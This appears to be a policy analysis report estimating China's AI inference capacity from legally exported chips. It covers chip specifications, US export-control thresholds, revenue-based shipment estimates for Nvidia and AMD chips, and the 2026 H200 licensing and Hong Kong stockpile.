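# Estimates of China's AI inference capacity from legally shipped chips

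## Inference, compliant chips and the export rules

China's AI companies rely heavily on chips that American firms design. Since October 2022 the United States has limited which of those chips may go to China, but much lawful trade has continued. Chinese buyers got some chips before any limit applied. They also bought compliant chips, which are weakened versions that Nvidia, the leading maker, designed to fall below the limits. More recently they have bought stronger chips under individual US licences. Together these chips make up China's legal stock, and the estimates in this report concern how much AI use the country can serve with it.

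Nobody knows exactly how much AI inference capacity China has from legally shipped chips, so analysts estimate the number of chips and then the work each can do. Nvidia reports its sales in dollars and does not say how many chips of each type went to China. The US government normally keeps its licence records confidential, and Chinese cloud companies do not publish lists of the chips in their data centres. The work a chip does also depends on the AI model it runs, the software and the hours it sits idle.

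*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that a country with more chips can answer more requests and can also make the same model more capable by spending more computing on each one.

### How a chip answers a request

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, whereas training produces the model. Engineers count the work in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Each request goes through two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the prompt, and it can work on thousands of tokens at once because the whole prompt is available from the start. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

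These stages strain different parts of the chip. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte, performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens needs about 1.4 quadrillion operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has an advertised peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second and would process the prompt in about 0.7 seconds at that rate. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, has a peak of 296 trillion and would need 4.7 seconds.

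The H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H100 at processing the prompt, but about a fifth faster at decode, the stage that writes the reply. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes of parameters from its memory, and it does very little arithmetic with them. Decode speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, enough for about 48 tokens a second, and the H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, enough for about 57.

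Real servers, however, write answers for many users at once. The chip reads the parameters once for the whole group, but each extra user adds arithmetic. Based on peak figures, and ignoring everything except the parameters, an H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous answers and an H100 at nearly 300. Memory size also limits how many conversations a chip can hold, because the chip must store a record of the text so far for each one, called the key-value cache.

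The Institute for Progress says that memory bandwidth is usually the bottleneck in inference, and arithmetic speed in training. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, largely agrees about inference but says training needs both. This seems right as a rule of thumb, but arithmetic speed matters more for inference when prompts are long or servers handle many requests at once, so any ranking of two chips for inference has to specify the workload.

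Analysts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed by that of an Nvidia H100. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, although it has 1.2 times the H100's memory bandwidth. Inference depends more on bandwidth than training does, so the unit suits training better.

The table gives rounded peak figures, as advertised or commonly quoted, for the usual version of each chip. It leaves out the doubled speeds Nvidia quotes for "sparse" arithmetic, which skips zeros.

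| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | 624 | 80 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500–5,000 | 288 | 8.0 | 2.3–2.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 640–750 | 64 | 1.6 | 0.3–0.4 |
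| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.76 |

The H200 has the same processor and arithmetic speed as the H100 but different high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. The H100 has five stacks, and the H200 has six of a newer kind. Both chips, like the H20, belong to the Hopper generation. The B300 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell.

The table's Huawei rows need more caution than its Nvidia rows. The 910C figures fit the Institute for Progress comparison, which gives the H200 about 32% more processing power and 50% more bandwidth. But the 910C appears to perform worse in practice. McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, found that it performs about 60% as well as an H100. He also notes that Huawei's chips at the time lacked native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format many models use, so the table's 8-bit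 speeds for the Ascends (and for the older A800) refer to whole-number arithmetic.

### The rules, and the chips Nvidia built around them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first general rule on AI chips in October 2022. Kendler (2022) told exporters in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the rule covered a chip only if it exceeded 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. A maker could therefore avoid the rule by keeping a chip below either threshold. Nvidia reduced the link speed. It sold China the A800 and later the H800, which kept the arithmetic and memory of the A100 and H100 but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. The slower links are a handicap when thousands of chips train a model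 together, but they matter much less for a model that fits on one chip or a few.

The test did not count memory bandwidth. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the link speed covered transfers to and from integrated circuits "other than volatile memories". Volatile memory holds a model while it runs, so a chip could read its own memory at any speed without getting closer to the limit.

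A year later BIS rewrote the test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) came out in October and took effect in November. It dropped link speed as a criterion, as the National Law Review explained, and kept the arithmetic threshold while adding a new one for density. The two measures work like this:

- **Total processing performance (TPP)** is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The old limit of 300 trillion at 16 bits comes to 4,800. An A800 scores 624 × 8, or 4,992, and so fell on the wrong side of the line, as did the H800.
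- **Performance density** is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. It catches small, fast chips that a buyer could gang together to make up a large one.

BIS also set a tier of controls below the main limit. According to Export Compliance Daily, it covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 avoids the first pair of thresholds because its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. It avoids the second because its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. The chip was almost certainly designed to fit the rule.

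Because BIS had again left memory bandwidth out of its limits, Nvidia could design a chip with a fraction of the H100's arithmetic performance but more bandwidth. Within weeks of the rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that one of the new China chips would outperform the H100 by over 20% in running language models. Nvidia had only samples at that point, so the figure doesn't measure performance in Chinese data centres, but it is close to the ratio of the two chips' bandwidths (4.0 to 3.35). AMD, Nvidia's smaller American rival, made the MI308X to meet the same limits.

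The omission of memory bandwidth from the 2023 rule fits BIS's stated concern, which was training. BIS wanted to catch chips below the 2022 limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily. Arithmetic performance is a reasonable measure for that purpose. Inference was a smaller part of the argument in 2023 than it later became. McGuire lists memory bandwidth and TPP as the two qualities that US controls cap, but neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule capped memory bandwidth.

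The US government added bandwidth to its export controls by letter. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Fortune (2025) reported that month that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308. The requirement stopped a trade then worth billions of dollars a quarter.

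Washington still banned unlicensed sales but soon became more open to granting licences. In July 2025, during a trade truce with China, the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales again, according to Fortune (2025). The first licences followed in August, but they brought Nvidia only about $60 million in H20 revenue. By then Chinese regulators were also limiting sales by banning H20 imports, apparently to push buyers towards domestic chips, the Institute for Progress wrote that December.

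On 8 December 2025, President Trump went much further by announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 is a full-strength Hopper chip. McGuire says it has over six times the H20's processing power. It also has a fifth more memory bandwidth.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January. It moved license applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200, at roughly 15,800 and 4,800, is well within both limits but still needs a license. The B300 exceeds both limits. A published BIS rule on chip sales now included a bandwidth limit, but that limit is well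 above the bandwidth of any chip China could lawfully buy before.

Under the export rules, the total processing performance of each product sent to China may not exceed half of what has gone to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of every shipment in the United States before export. Chips that Nvidia's manufacturer makes in Taiwan therefore travel to China through the United States. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that they incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country.

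All these rules concern chips that cross a border, but Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. BIS addressed this in a November 2026 rule, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) analyses. Exporters need a licence for chips that they know will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP (equivalent to about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters in China. Rented capacity can serve Chinese users, but it is not part of the legal stock, which consists of chips that have reached China.

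### Ordered, licensed, shipped, imported, installed

A headline number of chips for China may refer to any of five quantities, which differ greatly for the H200.

The count of chips ordered is the largest and least precise. No public register of orders exists, so reports often use licence applications, which show what sellers hoped to deliver. Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which announced the release of the normally secret records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS licensed over 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the number in the applications.

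A licence permits a sale but does not prove that it took place. The BIS tables, dated 11 May 2026, list the approved transactions as "Approved, not shipped". Chips count as shipped once the seller has sent them, which is normally when they appear in company revenue.

Chips that have shipped to China may not have reached the mainland. AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November 2026 while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 H200s by then, it said. US export law has treated Hong Kong like the mainland since before the AI chip rules, so a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse counts as having reached China under its US licence even though Beijing does not count it as having entered the mainland.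 James (2026) found in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, so some licensed chips may never enter it.

Installed chips are those in working data centres with power, cooling and software, and only they can run inference. Neither export licences nor sellers' accounts record them. To estimate installed capacity, an analyst has to start from one of the other four quantities and subtract the chips that aren't installed. For the H200, the choice of starting point alone can change the estimate from millions of chips to tens of thousands.

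## How many compliant chips were shipped

Nvidia reports its sales in dollars, so the number of chips has to be estimated from revenue. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and hardware, takes Nvidia's revenue from AI hardware, estimates how much came from each type of chip, and divides that amount by the chip's estimated price. For the H20, this gives about 1.5 million chips, roughly three quarters of the about 2 million AI chips that China bought legally from American firms up to mid-2025.

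### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its data centre revenue every quarter in two parts, networking and compute. Networking covers the cables and switches that link chips together. Compute covers the chips and any servers Nvidia sells them in. In the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, compute brought in $102.3 billion. Epoch deducts between 1% and 5% of that to exclude revenue from software and rented computing.

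Epoch then estimates China's part of compute revenue. Nvidia doesn't regularly disclose revenue by chip, so Epoch relies on executives' remarks on earnings calls and on China's share of Nvidia's total revenue. That share was about 13% in 2024, and Epoch attributes about 13% of compute revenue to the H20. This assumes that China's share of Nvidia's AI chip sales was roughly the same as its share of Nvidia's total sales, and that nearly all those AI chips were H20s. These assumptions aren't needed for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, because Nvidia (2025) disclosed that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, all before the US government began to require a licence on 9 April.

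The last input is the price. Reuters reported $12,000 to $15,000 per card in February 2024, and the hardware site TechPowerUp reported $12,000 that July. Epoch assumes $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025, with middle values of about $12,200 and $11,400. Leaving aside the small deduction for software, the calculation for the H20 goes like this:

- 13% of $102.3 billion is $13.3 billion. At $12,200 a chip, that pays for 1.09 million H20s.
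- The $4.6 billion from early 2025, at $11,400 a chip, pays for another 0.40 million.

So nearly $18 billion of revenue, at about $12,000 a chip, comes to roughly 1.5 million H20s.

Epoch's own total is 1,495,352 H20s. It comes from a Monte Carlo estimate, in which Epoch draws each uncertain input at random many times and collects the results. Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match the calendar, so Epoch also spreads each quarter's chips evenly over the months. The resulting table in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* shows H20 shipments rising from 139,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to 362,000 in the first quarter of 2025. Shipments total 963,000 for 2024 and 533,000 for 2025.

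The seven-digit total is much less precise than it looks. Epoch AI explains in *AI Chip Sales* that it leaves many figures unrounded only so that they add up slightly more accurately. Most of its 90% intervals (ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true value) span about a factor of two.

The next table shows how the H20 total changes with different inputs. It holds the disclosed $4.6 billion fixed and varies the price across Epoch's range. It also varies the China share in steps of two percentage points, which are illustrative because Epoch gives only an approximate figure for that share.

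| H20's share of compute revenue, February 2024 to January 2025 | Lowest prices ($10,000 in both years) | Middle prices ($12,200, then $11,400) | Highest prices ($15,000, then $13,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.59 million | 1.33 million | 1.10 million |
| 13% | 1.79 million | 1.49 million | 1.24 million |
| 15% | 1.99 million | 1.66 million | 1.38 million |

Price is a larger source of uncertainty than share. At a 13% share, the count ranges from 1.24 to 1.79 million depending on the price, while changing the share by two percentage points changes the count by about 170,000. The values in the corners of the table are unlikely because both inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction.

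The assumed price could be off in either direction. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions*, Reuters found that Nvidia had cut H20 prices because it had plenty of supply and Huawei was competing hard. A lower price means more chips for the same revenue. But if Nvidia sold some H20s inside complete servers, part of the revenue paid for other components, and the number of chips is lower than dividing revenue by price suggests. Epoch thinks this effect is modest for Nvidia as a whole, because firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers, and Epoch's price ranges are wide enough to cover the effect.

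The H20 total also includes some chips that never went to China. Epoch AI assigns every H20 to Chinese customers, but acknowledges in its notes on who owns the world's AI chips that Nvidia sold about $500 million of them to a customer outside China. At $11,400 each, that is around 44,000 chips, or 3% of the total, which is a small error compared with the uncertainty about price. The sale probably explains why Epoch's table has 17,000 H20s in the third quarter of 2025, even though Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter from May to July.

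### The earlier Nvidia chips and AMD's MI308X

The A800 and H800 were on sale for about a year, until the October 2023 rule ended their sale. Nvidia never disclosed revenue for either chip, so Epoch starts from China's share of Nvidia's data centre sales in that period, about 19%. It prices the A800 at $10,000 to $15,000, the range for the A100, and the H800 at $25,000 to $35,000, assuming it cost about as much as an H100. Reuters had reported a price of 2 million yuan (about $280,000) for a server with eight H800s, or $35,000 per chip including the rest of the server.

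This makes the combined revenue for the two chips more certain than the count of either. Epoch has to judge how Chinese spending was split between them, and an H800 cost about two and a half times as much as an A800. Moving $1 billion of revenue from the A800 to the H800 would remove about 83,000 A800s and add only about 33,000 H800s. Epoch counts about 120,000 of each, so an error of that size would change both counts considerably.

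In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk used these figures in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, its tally of China's computing power. The table gives ChinaTalk's counts, rounded. For the three chips that Nvidia designed for China, the unrounded counts exactly match the totals from Epoch's quarterly table, so the two sources amount to a single estimate. The ranges come from adding up the low ends and the high ends of Epoch's quarterly intervals. They are wider than a true 90% interval for the total would be, unless the quarterly estimates all erred in the same direction.

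| Chip | Main period of legal sale | Estimated number in China | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | No comparable range |
| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to late 2023 | 121,000 | 93,000–158,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Early to late 2023 | 116,000 | 94,000–144,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 1.18–1.89 million |
| AMD MI308X | Up to April 2025 | 32,500 | No comparable range |

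The A100 figure is the least certain of the Nvidia counts, as ChinaTalk points out. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so analysts can estimate how many it shipped more or less directly from China's spending on AI chips in those years. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, so analysts need both the total number sold and China's share of it. Epoch AI puts that share between 10% and 20%, so for a given worldwide total, the highest estimate is twice the lowest.

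The worldwide total for the early years is also poorly known. The A100 first shipped in June 2020, but Epoch's quarterly table begins in 2022. The table shows about 589,000 A100s sold worldwide between February and September of that year, just before the first US controls. If China's share was 10% to 20%, it received 59,000 to 118,000 of those, so at least 80,000 of ChinaTalk's 198,000 must have come from 2020 and 2021, which the table doesn't cover. Any A100s from this batch that still run are now four to six years old, and Epoch puts the typical life of such chips at three to six years. Neither count subtracts chips that have failed or been retired.

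The MI308X figure is weak for a different reason. AMD reports its AI chips together with its ordinary server processors, so the AI revenue is an estimate. AMD's main disclosure is that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion worldwide in 2024. ChinaTalk attributes the figure of 32,500 to Epoch AI, but Epoch AI writes in its notes on AMD that it is unclear whether the MI308X ever shipped in high volume. AMD took a charge of $800 million on the chip in the second quarter of 2025, after the new licence requirement. This suggests that AMD had prepared to sell a large number, but it doesn't show how many had already reached China.

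### Orders and deliveries in early 2025

Other analysts have estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, which is close to Epoch's 963,000, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In July 2024, TechNode's *Nvidia may earn $12 billion from shipping one million H20 AI chips* (2024) reported that SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship over a million H20s that year and earn more than $12 billion. In February 2025, Reuters reported that analysts estimated about 1 million H20s and over $12 billion for 2024. These figures match the earlier forecast, so the later estimate may just repeat it. Epoch also relied on the Reuters report to set its price range for the H20, and $12 billion for a million chips implies exactly the $12,000 price that Epoch treats as typical.

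*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) also puts the number of Nvidia chips legally delivered in 2024 at roughly one million. Blablová and Rahman wrote it for Epoch, so their figure isn't a separate check either.

Nvidia's own accounts are better evidence, at least for early 2025. Nvidia reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before 9 April and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion in the same quarter. Lost H20 sales lowered its forecast for the following quarter by about $8.0 billion. These figures imply a steep rise in demand. Epoch estimates that H20 revenue had averaged about $3.3 billion a quarter over the previous year, whereas it would have been $7.1 billion in the quarter to April without the licence requirement.

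Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge. In the transcript published as AllMind AI's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Nvidia said it had written down inventory and purchase commitments tied to orders received before 9 April. The charge reflects what Nvidia had spent or promised to spend on parts and finished chips, not lost sales. Dividing it by the selling price would not give a number of chips, and adding it to the unshipped revenue would count some of the same orders twice.

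The orders came mainly from three Chinese internet companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. In early April 2025, the news site The Information reported that they had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. The Institute for Progress (IFP) divided this by $12,000 per chip to get 1.33 million chips and urged the US government to block them. IFP treated these chips as pending, separate from the roughly 1 million H20s it believed were already in China.

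Nikkei Asia reported a lower number for the same three buyers, according to Klotz in *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*. It said they had accumulated around 1 million H20s and had asked Nvidia to deliver everything by the end of May. The chips would be worth over $12 billion if Nvidia had delivered all that were requested. At the usual price, $12 billion buys a million chips, so 1 million looks like the number requested, even though the article describes it as a stockpile. The licence requirement cut deliveries short before the end of May.

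The table sorts these figures by what they count. The chip numbers are based on a price per chip of $12,200 for the fiscal year to January 2025, $11,400 for Nvidia's later figures and $12,000 for the press reports.

| Figure | Value | Approximate chips | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 revenue, February 2024 to January 2025 (Epoch AI's estimate) | $13.3 billion | 1.09 million | Deliveries |
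| H20 revenue, late January to 9 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | 400,000 | Deliveries |
| Revenue Nvidia could not ship, April 2025 | $2.5 billion | 220,000 | Sales that did not happen |
| Loss in Nvidia's forecast, May to July 2025 | $8.0 billion | 700,000 | Expected sales that did not happen |
| The three companies' orders (The Information) | $16 billion or more | 1.33 million | Orders, probably delivered in part |
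| The three companies' requests (Nikkei Asia) | Over $12 billion | 1 million | Orders, delivered in part |

The $12 billion and the $16 billion probably describe the same buying rush, since they concern the same companies, the same chip and much the same months. This fits Nvidia's accounts, in which H20 sales in the quarter to April, the sales it could not complete and the lost sales it forecast total $15.1 billion, close to the reported $16 billion. If the two totals describe broadly the same demand, about 30% of it was delivered and the other $10.5 billion, around 920,000 chips, was not. The match can't be exact, because some of the deliveries probably filled older orders, other Chinese firms were also buying, and the forecast may have included sales that no customer had yet ordered.

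Adding the 1.3 million pending H20s to a count of deliveries overstates shipments. The total would be 2.3 million using IFP's count of 1 million, or 2.8 million using Epoch's 1.5 million. Both totals include hundreds of thousands of chips that Nvidia never shipped. The larger one also counts some chips twice, because Epoch's count already includes the roughly 400,000 that arrived in early 2025, some of which were probably part of the $16 billion in orders. IFP was right to keep deliveries and orders separate in April 2025, when the orders were still open. Blablová and Rahman note that the licence requirement then froze those orders. The small licensed sales after July 2025 did little to revive the trade.

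### A test against Nvidia's own totals

Nvidia rarely discloses how many chips it ships, but late in 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding sales to China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two processors in each chip separately. Epoch AI compared these totals with the results of its own model.

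| Generation, excluding China | Nvidia's count | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million | 15% too low |
| Both | 7 million | 6.84 million | 2% too low |

The combined total is very close to Huang's, but the Hopper estimate partly depends on his figures. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which at $25,000 a chip would mean about 5 million chips, a million more than Huang reported. Epoch raised its Hopper price ranges for 2024 and 2025, partly because of Huang's figures, and the higher prices lowered its chip count.

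Rounding can't explain the Blackwell underestimate, because 2.54 million Blackwells would contain about 5 million processors, well short of 6 million. Epoch suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. It may also have set the Blackwell price too high, since it used the prices of versions sold with Nvidia's own CPUs, and customers also bought some cheaper versions.

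This doesn't test the H20 count directly, because Huang left China out, but it suggests how far off the method can be when an analyst has to divide revenue between products and guess an average price. H20s are easier to count in that Nvidia disclosed their revenue for the quarter to April 2025, but their price is harder to estimate because only a few press reports give it. If Epoch had undercounted H20s by as much as it undercounted Blackwells, the real number would be about 1.76 million, which is still within the range that the price assumptions allow.

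### A much higher count for 2025

Figures from the market research firm IDC don't match Epoch's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports IDC's estimate that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million AI cards in China in 2025 and AMD shipped 160,000. Epoch's count for the same year is 533,000 H20s, about a quarter of IDC's figure for Nvidia.

The 2.2 million Nvidia cards that IDC counted can't all be H20s, because they would have cost $22 billion even at $10,000 each, the bottom of Epoch's price range. Epoch's 533,000 correspond to about $6 billion, most of which is the $4.6 billion that Nvidia disclosed. A likely explanation is that IDC included cheaper cards, whereas Epoch assumes no sales of lower-grade data centre cards such as the L40 and doesn't count gaming cards. IDC may also have included chips that came in through unofficial channels, or counted chips when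 finished servers reached Chinese customers, which can be months after Nvidia books the sale.

For the H20, the revenue method deserves more trust than IDC's total because its result has to agree with Nvidia's published accounts. If the extra cards in IDC's total exist but are less powerful, China has somewhat more legal inference hardware than the counts of leading chips show, and most of that additional hardware is suited to smaller models. The AMD discrepancy is harder to resolve. IDC's figure of 160,000 is about five times the MI308X count, and AMD discloses too little to rule out either. Even IDC's figure would be only about a tenth of the number of H20s.

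## Licensed sales since mid-2025 and the chips that were not installed

Since July 2025 the US government has permitted many more chip sales to China than have taken place. By May 2026 it had licensed the sale of over 879,000 AI chips, but by November journalists had confirmed deliveries of only a few tens of thousands to the mainland. Counting the licensed chips would have added more than 40% to the roughly 2 million that China already had, but almost none of the added chips could have served inference requests.

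### The H20 after July 2025

The H20 was the first chip to be licensed and then fail to sell. A few Chinese customers had received US licences by late August 2025. Fortune reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said at the time that the company could earn as much as $5 billion from the H20 in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, though she left that money out of its forecast. At the 2025 price of about $11,400 per chip, $5 billion would have paid for about 440,000 chips, more than Nvidia had delivered in the months before the licence requirement.

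Nvidia had earned about $50 million under all its licences by the time of a quarterly filing summarised by Game Industry Library (2025). That is the price of about 4,400 chips. In November 2025, Nvidia said that large orders never came because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China, according to VectorShift, which summarises earnings calls. By then, Beijing was discouraging purchases and Chinese chipmakers were taking over the market.

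Even the higher total of $60 million comes to about 5,000 H20s, or a third of 1% of those already in China. Capacity estimates can therefore treat the H20 stock as fixed since April 2025.

### A forecast for the H200, and the deliveries

The H200 looked more promising because it was much more powerful than the H20. Beijing could tell companies to do without the H20, which Chinese chips could partly replace, but refusing the H200 would hurt them more. In early 2026 the researcher Erich Grunewald forecast how many chips China would import legally under the new policy. He put the cap on exports at about 890,000 H200-equivalents, probably because the January rule limits China's share of each product to half of what American customers receive. He gave a 70% chance that exports would reach the cap and a 10% chance that there would be almost none. If the remaining 20% covers outcomes around half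 the cap, his forecast implies an average of about 700,000 H200-equivalents.

By 11 May, BIS had approved licences for 879,000 chips, which is within 2% of his cap, although that count includes AMD chips and doesn't convert them to H200-equivalents. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described a growing group of licensed buyers but negligible deliveries.

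Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS and is responsible for the licences, also told a House committee on 14 July that the number of H200s and equivalent chips shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. He had a political reason to play down the exports, because he was defending the licensing policy before Congress, but Nvidia's revenue supports his account. China made up no more than 1% of the company's $89.0 billion data centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, which is at most about $890 million. That would buy about 36,000 H200s at $25,000 each, the average price Jensen Huang gave for Hopper chips.

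Nvidia's filing for the same quarter also lists a much larger figure, $7.9 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong. This figure doesn't measure chip sales to China, because Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters and warns that the chips may ship elsewhere. It also covers everything Nvidia sells, including gaming cards.

The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that a few other technology companies might soon get similar amounts. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. If "several" means three to six, the mainland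 had received 30,000 to 60,000 chips this way. Small quantities also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes, AsiaOne reported, but nobody has given a number for those.

Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, or 2.2% of its $107.6 billion data centre revenue. No published source gives the price of a licensed H200. At $20,000 to $30,000 each, the revenue would represent 80,000 to 120,000 chips, or fewer if some of it came from complete servers.

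| Date in 2026 | Figure | Approximate chips | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Applications to BIS | 3.4 million | Sales that companies hoped to make |
| 11 May | US licences since December 2025 | 879,000 | Sales that Washington permitted |
| July | Approvals under discussion in Beijing | Under 200,000 | Purchases that Beijing might permit |
| August | Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent | 20,000 | Chips on the mainland |
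| 25 October | Licensed Hopper sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter | 80,000–120,000 | Chips sold |
| Early November | Deliveries to several internet companies | 30,000–60,000 | Chips on the mainland |
| Early November | Stockpile in Hong Kong | 600,000 | Chips in storage |

Deliveries fall between the two outcomes to which Grunewald gave probabilities, none and the cap of 890,000 chips, but are much closer to none. Even the highest estimate of sales, 120,000 chips plus the 36,000 that the July quarter could have included, is less than a fifth of the cap. His forecast was of exports, however, and under US law a chip in Hong Kong has been exported to China. If all 600,000 stored chips count, exports reached two thirds of the cap while the mainland received almost no chips, so a correct forecast of exports would still have been a poor forecast of capacity.

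### Who owns the chips in Hong Kong

Chinese customers can't have paid for most of the stockpile of 600,000 H200s. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost $15 billion, about six times the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October.

The most likely explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of the chips. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. A company doesn't normally record revenue for chips it has moved to a warehouse but not sold. About 500,000 unsold chips and 100,000 sold ones would make 600,000, but this is only a rough match, because some of the sold chips probably came out of the 500,000 and some had already left for the mainland.

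This explanation has two problems. Kessler said in July that very few chips had reached Hong Kong or the mainland, so nearly the whole stockpile would have had to arrive in less than four months. The 25% US tariff on 600,000 chips at full price would also have been $3.75 billion, and it would be strange for Nvidia to pay that much on chips without buyers. Some of the stock may therefore have been elsewhere, waiting to go to Hong Kong. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people, and no published account reconciles it with Nvidia's books, so it is best treated as a rough estimate of the chips set aside for China.

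Ownership matters because it determines who can release the chips. Beijing's approval would be enough if Chinese companies had paid for them, but if Nvidia owns them, Nvidia also has to be willing to sell, and it hasn't been since November. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and that its forecast included no such sales. AsiaOne noted that she did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

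Several things changed just before her announcement. Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, resigned on 12 November. New US export rules came out on 16 November, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), and Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee export controls on the day of the announcement. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) described the new management as clearly more cautious about China. Beijing's refusal to approve large imports could also explain the halt, even if Nvidia's attitude had not changed, since there was little point in shipping more chips to a full warehouse.

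Nvidia may not need Chinese buyers for this stock. On the same earnings call, as translated in Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), the company said customers were renewing long-term rentals of Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and the cloud companies it supplies were using all their Nvidia chips. Nvidia could therefore sell unsold H200s in Hong Kong to buyers in other countries, if it can get permission to move them there.

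### Where each government would let the chips run

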